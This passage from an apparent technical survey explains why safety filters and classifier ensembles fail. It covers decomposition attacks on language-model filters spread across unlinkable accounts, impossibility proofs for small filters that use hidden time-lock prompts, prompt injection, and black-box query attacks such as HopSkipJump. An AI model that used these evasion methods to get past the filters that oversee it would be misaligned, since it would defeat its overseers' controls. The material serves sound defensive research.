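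The natural defence is to judge a user's requests together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated how well this can work when the attacker spreads requests over accounts that the service can't connect. Their ideal filter has the whole history of requests and knows exactly which function each one supplies, but not who will combine the answers. They first assume that the attacker tries each request only once, and that nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest requests for the same functions. The lowest success rate to which the filter can hold the attacker is then

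1 − B/D,

where B is the average number of honest requests that the filter blocks and D is the number that it must block to stop every harmful task.

One of their test sets has 91 harmful programming tasks, which need 365 functions between them, and one honest request for each function. To stop a task, the filter has to block one of its functions for everybody, so D is 91. Complete protection therefore requires blocking 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. If the filter may block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and the attacker still succeeds 96% of the time. With the 11,393 honest requests that the researchers collected, complete protection requires blocking 17.5%.

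The result depends on how honest users behave. If they ask for these functions from established accounts while the attacker uses new ones, the filter can block new accounts with little effect on honest users. However, Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when the attacker can keep retrying.

### Can a small filter guard a large model?

A filter may also fail because it has too little time to analyze a text. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which filters must accept or reject text quickly after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length.

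Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters that run much faster than the model they protect can fail. For any source of innocent prompts that vary enough, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that the harmful prompts draw forbidden answers from the model, but no such filter can tell them from the innocent ones.

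The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that is quick to lock but takes a set number of computing steps to open, and the steps must be done in sequence, so extra processors don't help. The original design, from 1996, uses repeated squaring. A toy version starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 55, which gives 16. Someone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can take a shortcut by using Euler's theorem to reduce the exponent from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 24. When the primes are very large, cryptographers believe that nobody can skip the long series of squarings without knowing the factors.

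This belief is unproved. Quantum computers could break the original design, though newer designs rely on a problem that may be hard even for them. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) adds that such guarantees apply to the number of computing steps, not elapsed time, so a filter on faster hardware can complete more of the puzzle in the same time.

The formal guarantee also needs a very large gap between the model's steps and the filter's. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, presents a version in which the model takes about t steps per token and the theorem covers filters with far fewer than t^ε steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and t were a trillion, a filter with a million steps would be outside the guarantee. In practice, a filter with a tenth of the model's steps might still fail, because it couldn't open the puzzle in time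 if repeated squaring has no shortcut at all.

The theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues exclude this case because anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and because someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. These reasons concern cost and trust, so a provider willing to pay for a second large model could still use it as a filter.

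The theorem uses a purpose-built model that behaves like an ordinary one except in a special mode, where it opens hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside. In their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem doesn't show that attackers can already jailbreak an arbitrary deployed model, meaning get it to give forbidden answers. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further, concluding that there will apparently always be a way through the protections.

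In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend using a special model as a counterexample. An outside body that imposes a filter may have no access to the model's internals, so the filter has to work for every model, and a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also report that simple encodings raised the share of jailbreak prompts that one small filter missed from 34% to as much as 88%. Because a capable model can easily decode these prompts, the result is evidence that small filters are poor at decoding text. It doesn't show that anyone has hidden a request behind an unbreakable puzzle.

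The special model gives its forbidden answers openly, so a second filter that checked the answers and recognised forbidden ones would stop them. Ball and colleagues have another theorem for filters that read both prompt and answer, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the proof constructs a new measure of harm along with the new model, and evaluating that measure can take far longer than the filter has. As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, the new measure can also count answers as harmful when their prompts were innocent by the original measure.

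Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem gives reason to worry about such harm, which may become clear only after somebody acts on the answer. It doesn't show that filters must miss plain instructions for building a weapon.

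### What if a filter blocks whatever it can't read?

Blocking unreadable text stops messages in an obvious code, but it also stops honest users who paste in unusual data or write in a language that the filter handles badly. The theorem about weak filters still applies, because its disguised prompts look like ordinary ones. A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts can block only slightly more than 1% of the disguised prompts, so stopping 99% of them would mean blocking nearly 99% of innocent prompts too.

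The theorem requires innocent prompts to vary enough to leave room for hidden content, so it would not apply to a service that accepted only 50 fixed questions. Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar system in which the provider approves every possible input and output in advance. The model then works as a large lookup table, but checking every combination of answers could still take an unreasonable amount of work.

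A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, to try to destroy anything hidden in the wording. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive the same edits. No current method produces watermarks that survive all edits, so the theorem leaves open whether thorough paraphrasing would work.

Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a more principled way to refuse uncertain cases, which comes from a 2020 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. Suppose the correct rule belongs to a known family of rules. For each new input, the filter checks whether any two rules in the family fit all the training examples but disagree about that input. If so, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that all the fitting rules share. That answer must be right because the correct rule is one of them, so an attacker cannot cause a wrong answer by choosing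 strange inputs.

The filter may abstain too often on honest inputs. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that this is rare, but their proof sketch shows only that any given pair of rules that fit the training data rarely disagrees. Suppose that every training message was harmless and that the family contains, for each possible message, a rule that forbids only that message. Then for every new message, some pair of fitting rules disagrees, so the filter always abstains.

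The same trade-off appears in work on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who found that classifiers did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context. They argue that a fixed policy either lets such attacks through or blocks legitimate requests.

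Amer and colleagues say that wrongly blocking a text can itself be dangerous, since a blocked answer may contain a warning or a remedy. They recommend that a rule about meaning or effect set a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker, rather than require that a system never produce the forbidden content.

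## Does combining several classifiers close the gaps?

A system that has to stop harmful inputs can use an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose outputs are combined into one decision, for instance by taking a majority vote or by blocking anything that at least one member flags. If three classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three miss the same attack only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

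*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if the members of an ensemble fail independently, the chance that their majority vote fails falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. With 11 independent members that each fail on 10% of inputs, the majority fails on about 0.03%.

This reasoning applies to an attacker who designs an input to fool one model and hopes that it also fools the others. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can search for an input that fools enough members at once. Those members' failures aren't independent, because the attacker chose the input to fool them all.

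### Why isn't independence enough?

An ensemble takes an input and returns a label, so it is itself a classifier, and the proofs based on concentration of measure apply to it. If the system blocks whatever any detector flags, the attacker needs just one input that is within the perturbation budget and that no detector flags. Such inputs can be close to the attacker's starting input even if they are extremely rare among random inputs.

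The Gaussian example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose harmful inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions. Each of three detectors is assigned its own coordinate and misses the inputs for which that coordinate is above 1.28. Each detector then misses 10% of harmful inputs, and because the misses are independent, only 0.1% get past all three.

If all three coordinates of a harmful input are 0, an attacker has to move it 1.28 to fool one detector. To fool all three, the attacker has to move it 1.28 in each of three perpendicular directions, a total distance of 1.28 × √3 = 2.22. Adding two detectors cuts the number of random attacks that get through by a factor of 100, but the attacker has to move the input only 1.7 times as far. With k detectors, the distance is 1.28 × √k. A hundred detectors would miss only one random attack in 10¹⁰⁰, but a change of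 12.8 would fool them all. That is less than a quarter of the distance from the origin to a typical input in this space, which is about 55.

Two detectors with opposite weaknesses would do much better. If one misses inputs whose first coordinate is above 1.28 and the other misses those with a first coordinate below −1.28, no input gets past both. Their failures aren't independent, since each rules out the other. A defender should therefore combine detectors that can't both be fooled by the same change.

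### How many harmless inputs does an ensemble block?

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. If five detectors each have a rate of 1% and the system blocks whatever any of them flags, it blocks between 1% and 5% of harmless inputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The figure is 4.9% if the mistakes are independent and 1% if all five detectors always make the same ones. But detectors that differ enough to catch different attacks will probably also make different mistakes on harmless inputs.

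The designer can keep the total false positive rate at 1% by making each detector more lenient, with a rate of about 0.2%, but each one then misses more attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this cancelled the benefit. The defence added random noise to an image and flagged it if the network's scores shifted in an unusual way. With one kind of noise, it caught 17% of the images from a fairly simple adaptive attack. A version with ten kinds of noise needed looser thresholds to keep the same false positive rate, and caught only 10%. A refined attack then escaped detection every time.

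By contrast, a majority vote reduces false alarms but is easier to evade. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, and their mistakes are independent, at least three will wrongly flag the same input only about once in 100,000. But the attacker has to fool only three detectors instead of five.

*AdROD* (2026), a defence for the software that detects objects around self-driving cars, keeps every object that any member of its ensemble detects. An attacker who wants to hide an object therefore has to hide it from every member, but the defence also produces more false alarms. Attacks succeeded less often as the ensemble grew from 2 to 30 members, with little further gain beyond 10. Accuracy on ordinary scenes fell slightly, because each extra member can add false detections.

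### Can one image fool several defences?

In 2017, Warren He and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic test of whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each one worked, and measured how much they had to change the input, in ℓ2 distance, to fool it.

The first combination was feature squeezing, which runs the same network on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so each should cover the other's weakness. The system flags an image if the network's answers on the three versions differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling ordinary images from attacked ones when the attackers did not know about the defence. The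 adaptive attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST it needed an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 for an undefended network.

On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed weaker than colour reduction, which is one of its parts. The attacks changed images by an average of 0.60 to get past the combination and 0.95 to get past colour reduction alone. This is probably an artefact of the attacks. An image that gets past the combination will usually also fool the network on the colour-reduced copy, so the attack on colour reduction alone could most likely have succeeded with a smaller change.

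The second defence used 21 classifiers for MNIST. One generalist classified all ten digits, and 20 specialists each classified a subset chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. The designers hoped that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists together. Warren He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random for each image and tried to make all of those classifiers output it. They succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.50, which is 81% more than a single network required.

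The third combination joined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. One examines the image itself, one examines the activity of a network's inner layers, and one checks whether the activity in the final hidden layer is unusual. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. To attack it, Warren He and colleagues treated the classifier and its detectors as a single network with an extra class, "adversarial", which the network outputs whenever a detector flags the image. They could then run an ordinary attack that aimed for any wrong answer except that one. On CIFAR-10, the change needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three, still far below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

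They also made adversarial examples for each detector separately and tested them on the other two:

| Examples made to fool | Fool the image detector | Fool the inner-layer detector | Fool the final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The final-layer detector catches only 4% of the examples that fool the image detector, so adding it to the image detector would help almost nothing. An attacker who targeted only the inner-layer detector would still get at least 43% of those examples past all three, since the image detector catches 49% of them and the final-layer detector 8%.

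Warren He and colleagues suggest that the joint attack needs so little extra change to the input partly because examples that fool one detector often fool the others. A lack of such transfer wouldn't stop the attack, though, because the attacker optimises against all the detectors together.

### Does training the members to be different help?

If members share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile features, a designer might try to make them learn different ones. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences, including three that took this approach, and broke all 13.

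One ensemble was trained to make its members disagree about the wrong answers. Two members might both classify an image as "cat", but one would rank "dog" second and the other "ship". The ensemble's designers reported 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), but most of this apparent robustness came from stopping the attack too early. Tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%, and repeated runs and a second kind of attack reduced it to zero.

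A second ensemble borrowed error-correcting codes from telecommunications. Each member answers a yes-or-no question about the image, and each class has its own pattern of correct answers. With five members and four classes, for example, the patterns could be:

| Class | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Cat | 00000 |
| Dog | 11100 |
| Bus | 00111 |
| Ship | 11011 |

The system picks the class whose pattern is closest to the members' answers. Any two patterns differ in at least three places, so one wrong answer doesn't change the result, and 10000 is still closest to "cat". These patterns protect against a few accidental errors, but an attacker can choose which answers to flip. Flipping the first two gives 11000, which is closest to "dog". The actual defence had a reported robust accuracy of 57% at about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found that its implementation computed the scores in a numerically unstable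 way that masked the gradient. After they removed the unstable steps, their attack brought the accuracy below 5%.

The third defence, EMPIR, took a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that stored their numbers with very low precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' outputs and attacked the average. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 1.5%, even though it wasn't fully suited to a majority vote.

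Training networks on differently processed images doesn't make them very independent either. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studied a defence that can combine up to 72 networks, each trained on images changed in a different way. Some changes are reversible, such as flips and rotations, and others lose information, such as compression and blurring. Adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on reversible changes about 60% of the time on average. An attack on a single member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to about 33%.

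Ensembles based on irreversible changes kept an accuracy of around 50%, and adding more members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness came mainly from the irreversible processing, not from having several networks. Even the 50% may be too high, because they tested these ensembles only with transfer attacks. They couldn't compute gradients through an irreversible step, but Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard workaround, which is to replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

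Error-correcting codes may still have some value. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) redesigned an ensemble based on these codes and found it more robust to adaptive attacks than an ordinary ensemble of networks, and adversarial training improved it further. They acknowledge that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

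### What happened to "Ensemble everything everywhere"?

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a more ambitious defence, which builds an ensemble out of a single network. The defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them to the network as one stack. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each score every class. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, does the same to each class's scores across the layers, and then takes the third-highest score for each class. This prevents one or two layers with extreme scores from determining the result.

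The results looked impressive for a method that did not require adversarial training. With the published code, robust accuracy against AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result was higher than the current RobustBench record of 44.8%. The images produced by attacks also suggested that the robustness was real. When an attacker started from a plain grey image and changed it without limit until the network assigned it to a chosen class, the result looked to people like that class. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce something like static.

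Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that most of the measured robustness came from gradient masking. They plotted how the loss varies with changes to the image, and the surface had so many spikes that an attack following the gradient would get stuck. Random noise caused many of the spikes. CrossMax also contributed to the masking because each class's final score depends on only a few layers at a time, and a small change to the image can switch which layers those are.

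They also retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Their own attack used only known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version, and then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise, and added refinements such as more steps and a different loss function. The table gives the defence's remaining accuracy on 100 test images after each addition.

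| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + replacing CrossMax with an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + further refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defence still helps, since an ordinary network scores zero at this budget, but it is far less robust than networks with adversarial training. The recognisable pictures were poor evidence of robustness, because a network can have gradients that make sense to people without being robust.

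The evaluators also made a mistake, which led the first version of their report to put the defence's accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) tried to reproduce the result, failed, and found the reason in their code, as he explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the change to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. The evaluators acknowledged the error within days and published the corrected figures above. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

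Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of the network. He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people made the same mistakes as the network, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. Two selected images can't explain a drop from 48% to 14%, but Bartoldson and colleagues found similarly ambiguous images among the failures of their best network.

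### Does it help to pick a member at random?

Some ensembles choose one member at random for each input. This takes no more computation than a single classifier, and the attacker has to choose how to change the input without knowing which member will answer. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how much this can help. They measure a classifier's adversarial risk, η, the average chance of a wrong answer when the attacker makes the best permitted change to each input.

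Suppose that two members each have a risk of 50%, and that 100 images divide up as follows.

| Images | What the attacker can do | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fool either member, but not both with the same change | 1/2 |
| 30 | Fool both with one change | 1 |
| 50 | Fool neither | 0 |

Picking each member half the time gives 20 × ½ + 30 = 40 expected errors, so the risk falls from 50% to 40%. The whole gain comes from the 20 images for which the members' weaknesses are incompatible. In general, if r is the share of such images, the risk with an even choice is

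½(η₁ + η₂ − r).

This is lower than the better member's risk only if r exceeds the difference between η₁ and η₂. If the second member had a risk of 80%, for example, more than 30% of images would have to be in the first row. Otherwise, the best policy is to use the better member every time. An uneven choice, such as 90% for one member and 10% for the other, is never better than both of these policies.

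For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag rank the members from the lowest risk, η₁, to the highest, η_M. The ensemble's risk can't be higher than η_M or lower than the smallest of the numbers

η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M.

Dividing risks of 50%, 60% and 90% by 1, 2 and 3 gives 50%, 30% and 30%, so no way of choosing among the three members can bring the risk below 30%. Even reaching 30% would require members that can almost never be fooled by the same perturbation, which is unlikely in practice because attacks that fool one classifier often fool others.

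*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people who adjust their own data to get a favourable decision. Choosing between two classifiers at random, with equal probability, can beat any fixed one. This helps most when people who should be refused can adjust their data to pass either classifier alone but not both.

Early tests of random ensembles greatly overstated their robustness, and Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) explained why in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The usual attack followed the gradient of the members' average loss. Suppose an ensemble has two linear members, an image lies a distance of 1 from each of their boundaries, in perpendicular directions, and the attacker's ℓ2 budget is 1.2. The average gradient points diagonally between the two boundaries, so a step of 1.2 along it moves the image only 0.85 towards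 each. The image crosses neither boundary, and the ensemble appears safe. A step of 1.2 straight towards either boundary would have fooled that member and made the ensemble wrong half the time.

Their attack goes through the members one at a time. For each one, it tries a change that would fool that member, and keeps the change if the ensemble does no better. They tried it on a 2020 ensemble whose second network had trained on adversarial examples made to fool the first. With a small network on CIFAR-10, the ensemble had scored 61.1% under the old attack, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Under the new attack, the ensemble scored 40.7%, so adding the second network had made the defence worse.

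Another of their tests shows that low transfer gives little protection. They used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, but none of those made for itself. An ensemble that picked one of the three at random would be right about two thirds of the time if each adversarial example could fool only one network. Its accuracy was 43% under the old attack and 15% under the new one, whose adversarial examples fooled more than two and a half of the three networks on average.

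Random choice is also weak against an attacker who can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a random defence may give a different answer each time it receives the same input. If it classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 90%, the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 44, even without learning anything between attempts. In the example of the 100 images, the attacker would eventually succeed on all 50 vulnerable ones, which would remove the benefit of choosing at random.

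Lucas and colleagues also made fixed versions of three random defences by reusing the same noise for every input. Randomised smoothing was just as robust with fixed noise once it averaged about five noisy copies, so its robustness in these tests came from the averaging. The result was less clear for a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image generator. It scored 67% with fixed noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 88% when the noise was fully random. Some of that difference could be because the random version was harder to attack properly.

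### Can a cascade be weaker than its members?

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little computation screens every input and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Constitutional Classifiers++, a set of safeguards for language models from the AI company Anthropic, uses a cascade. This design saves computation, and it reduces false positives because the system blocks an input only if both classifiers flag it. For the same reason, an attacker has to evade only one of them, and the first may be easier to evade. The designer can compensate by having the first classifier pass on anything slightly suspicious, but the second then runs more often.

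Some researchers had built cascades of classifiers that can each certify their own answers. A cascade runs the classifiers in order and returns the first certified answer. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's guarantee can be false even if every individual certificate is correct.

Suppose the first classifier can't certify its answer for a photograph of a bus, so the cascade uses the second, which certifies "bus". The attacker then changes the photograph slightly, and the first classifier certifies "panda" for the new image. The second classifier would still output "bus", as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade doesn't use its answer. The attack works without invalidating either certificate, because it changes which classifier gives the answer.

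Mangal and colleagues showed that this happens with real networks. One cascade classified 97% of test images correctly and certified those answers as robust, but its accuracy under their attack was 11%. In almost all their experiments, the cascade was less robust under attack than its best single member was guaranteed to be. They also describe a voting rule that preserves the guarantee. It can certify more images than any single member, but only if the members are neither too similar nor too different. Mangal and colleagues leave open how to train such members.

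### When does a combination help?

The clearest gains come from combining classifiers that are already robust. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained several networks in sequence, each on adversarial examples made for the ensemble so far, and picked among them at random. They used their own stronger attack to measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network design | One robust network | Several, trained separately | Several, trained in sequence |
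|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 members) | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 (5 members) | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 (4 members) | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

These gains of three to five points are modest, but they are believable because the attack was designed for this kind of ensemble. Between 70% and 90% of the improvement came from simply combining several adversarially trained networks, with no effort to make them different. However, the gains were measured with only one attack attempt per image.

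Results are similar for malware, spam and network intrusion detection. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested 12 detectors, including ensembles that mix neural networks with decision trees, against 15 attack methods on five datasets. Combining models didn't reliably make them more robust to adaptive attackers. Adversarial training on a weighted mixture of attacks did better. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) describes conflicting earlier results on network intrusions. One study found that voting ensembles were not necessarily better than single models, while another found an improvement. The paper attributes such differences to which models were combined, the type of attack and how researchers ran the test.

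For text, *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes that advanced transferable attacks can deceive several members of an ensemble at once. It adds that the combining rule can be a weak point. Some ensembles use an extra model to weight each member, and if that model isn't robust, it may give the most weight to the members that are easiest to fool.

Classifiers that examine different kinds of evidence are more likely to have incompatible weaknesses than several networks that look at the same pixels. For example, one filter can check the prompts to a language model and another can check the answers. The attacker then has to find a request that looks harmless and also makes the model disguise its answer in a form the attacker can read. That may be possible, but it is harder than disguising the prompt alone. *AdROD* varied both the members' weights and how they process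 an image. Neither kind of variation gave strong protection on its own, but the two together did much better.

An ensemble can also be worthwhile even if it only makes attacks harder. Fooling the defences that He and colleagues broke required changes up to several times as large as fooling an undefended network did, which could matter if the attacker can alter the input only slightly. A detector that the attacker doesn't know about can be even more useful. In their transfer tests, the image detector caught 79% of the examples made to fool the final-layer detector, but only because the attacker hadn't taken the image detector into account.

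These gains also require more computation. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, an ensemble that averages the outputs of four ResNet-18 networks reached 52.2%, with four times the computation of a single network. They point out that one larger adversarially trained network could achieve about the same robustness with the same computation.

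## What can an attacker learn from yes-or-no answers?

Most of the attacks on ensembles described so far used the members' gradients. An outsider who can only submit inputs sees much less, perhaps just "blocked" or "allowed", and each answer carries at most one bit of information. But the attacker can choose each input based on earlier answers. A few thousand answers are often enough to find an adversarial example nearly as close to the original as one computed from the gradient, and researchers have used billions of answers to copy small networks almost exactly.

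### How do the answers locate the boundary?

A decision-based attacker does best to start with two inputs, one on each side of the decision boundary. The attacker submits the point halfway between them and learns from the answer which half of the line contains a crossing. Repeating this with the remaining half, 20 times in all, locates a crossing to within 1/2²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original distance.

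The three-pixel classifier from earlier labels an image "stripe" when the first pixel minus twice the second plus the third is above 0.1. The image (0.20, 0.50, 0.80) gets "plain", and the same image with a black middle pixel gets "stripe". An attacker who repeatedly halves the gap between the two tries middle-pixel values of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 (all "stripe"), then 0.469 and 0.453 (both "plain"), closing in on 0.45. Lowering the middle pixel by 0.05 is thus enough to change the label. Similar searches show that the first or third pixel has to rise by 0.10. The weights are inversely proportional to these changes, so their ratio must be 1 : −2 : 1, which is correct.

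That takes about 60 queries, whereas an attacker who sees the scores needs four. Once the attacker knows the weights, they can calculate the smallest change that reaches the boundary, which is (+0.017, −0.033, +0.017), an ℓ2 distance of 0.041.

The same method on a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 numbers, would take about 61,000 queries. A network's boundary also curves, so the result would hold only near one point. Practical attacks use a rougher estimate of the direction and update it as they go.

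### How does an attacker follow the boundary?

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind to work on large image networks. It starts from an image that already gets a wrong answer, such as random static, and moves it towards the original photograph. In each round, the attack takes a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small step towards the original. If the answer is still wrong, it keeps the new image. Otherwise it goes back and tries another random step.

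The attack adjusts its step length as it goes. Close to a flat boundary, about half of sideways steps should stay on the wrong-answer side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves within the length of a step, so the attack shortens its steps. It stops when it can no longer get closer to the original.

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's median change was an ℓ2 distance of about 0.13, compared with 0.15 for a leading white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. On MNIST, the white-box attack's median change was smaller, at 1.3 compared with 1.7. Because the Boundary Attack had less information about the classifier, it relied on many queries. On an ImageNet network, it used 1.2 million per image before it stopped improving, though it needed far fewer to find changes too small to notice.

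Gradient masking doesn't stop the Boundary Attack, which never uses a gradient. Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, which leaves their gradients close to zero. A simple gradient attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Its median change on CIFAR-10 was 0.20, compared with 0.13 without distillation.

They also tried two commercial services from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the name that each service returned. The services were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few images needed only tiny changes, but most needed an average change of roughly 0.03 to 0.1 per pixel value, which left slightly visible noise in some of them.

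### How can random probes reveal a direction?

The Boundary Attack wastes the answers to its failed steps. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every answer to estimate which way the boundary faces. Their attack, HopSkipJump, repeats four steps:

1. Search by halving along the line between the current wrong-answer image and the original, and stop just on the wrong-answer side of the boundary.
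2. Make many tiny random changes to this image and record which ones keep the wrong answer.
3. Average the changes, reversing each one that restored the original answer. The average points roughly straight across the boundary, away from the original answer.
4. Take a large step in that direction, halving its length until the answer is wrong, and return to step 1.

Suppose the boundary is flat and the input has d numbers. A random probe of length 1 lies almost entirely along the boundary. Its component straight across is only about 1/√d, and the answer gives the sign of that component. Once the attack has reversed the probes on the wrong side, all these components point the same way, and their average is √(2/(πd)), or 0.0144 when d is 3,072. The sideways parts mostly cancel. After B probes, their average has a length of about 1/√B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true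 direction, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one, is therefore about

1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

In the earlier Gaussian example, a random step typically had to be about 129 long to cross a boundary 2.33 away. The table shows how much shorter the step can be after some probing.

| Probes | Cosine with the true direction | Step needed to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 5.6 |
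| 3,072 | 0.62 | 3.7 |
| 20,000 | 0.90 | 2.6 |

Even a cosine of 0.14 is useful, because the attack makes a new estimate in every round. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in the first round and gradually more in later rounds.

The probes have to start very close to the boundary, again because of concentration of measure. For a CIFAR-10 image, each probe is 1/3,072 as long as the current distance to the original, and only about 1/55 of that length points across the boundary, which is about 1/170,000 of the distance. If the starting point were much further from the boundary than that, nearly every probe would get the same answer. The halving in step 1 therefore continues until the point is that close, which takes 18 queries.

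Chen and colleagues proved that if the boundary is smooth, a version of the attack that uses the exact gradient converges to a point where the line back to the original input meets the boundary at a right angle, as it would at the nearest point. But a curved boundary can have many such points, and the proof doesn't show that the attack finds the nearest one.

### How many queries does a good attack need?

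Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on networks without adversarial training. The table gives the median ℓ2 change after a fixed number of queries per image.

| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen wrong answer | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
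| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong answer | Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, a chosen wrong answer | Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| | HopSkipJump | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

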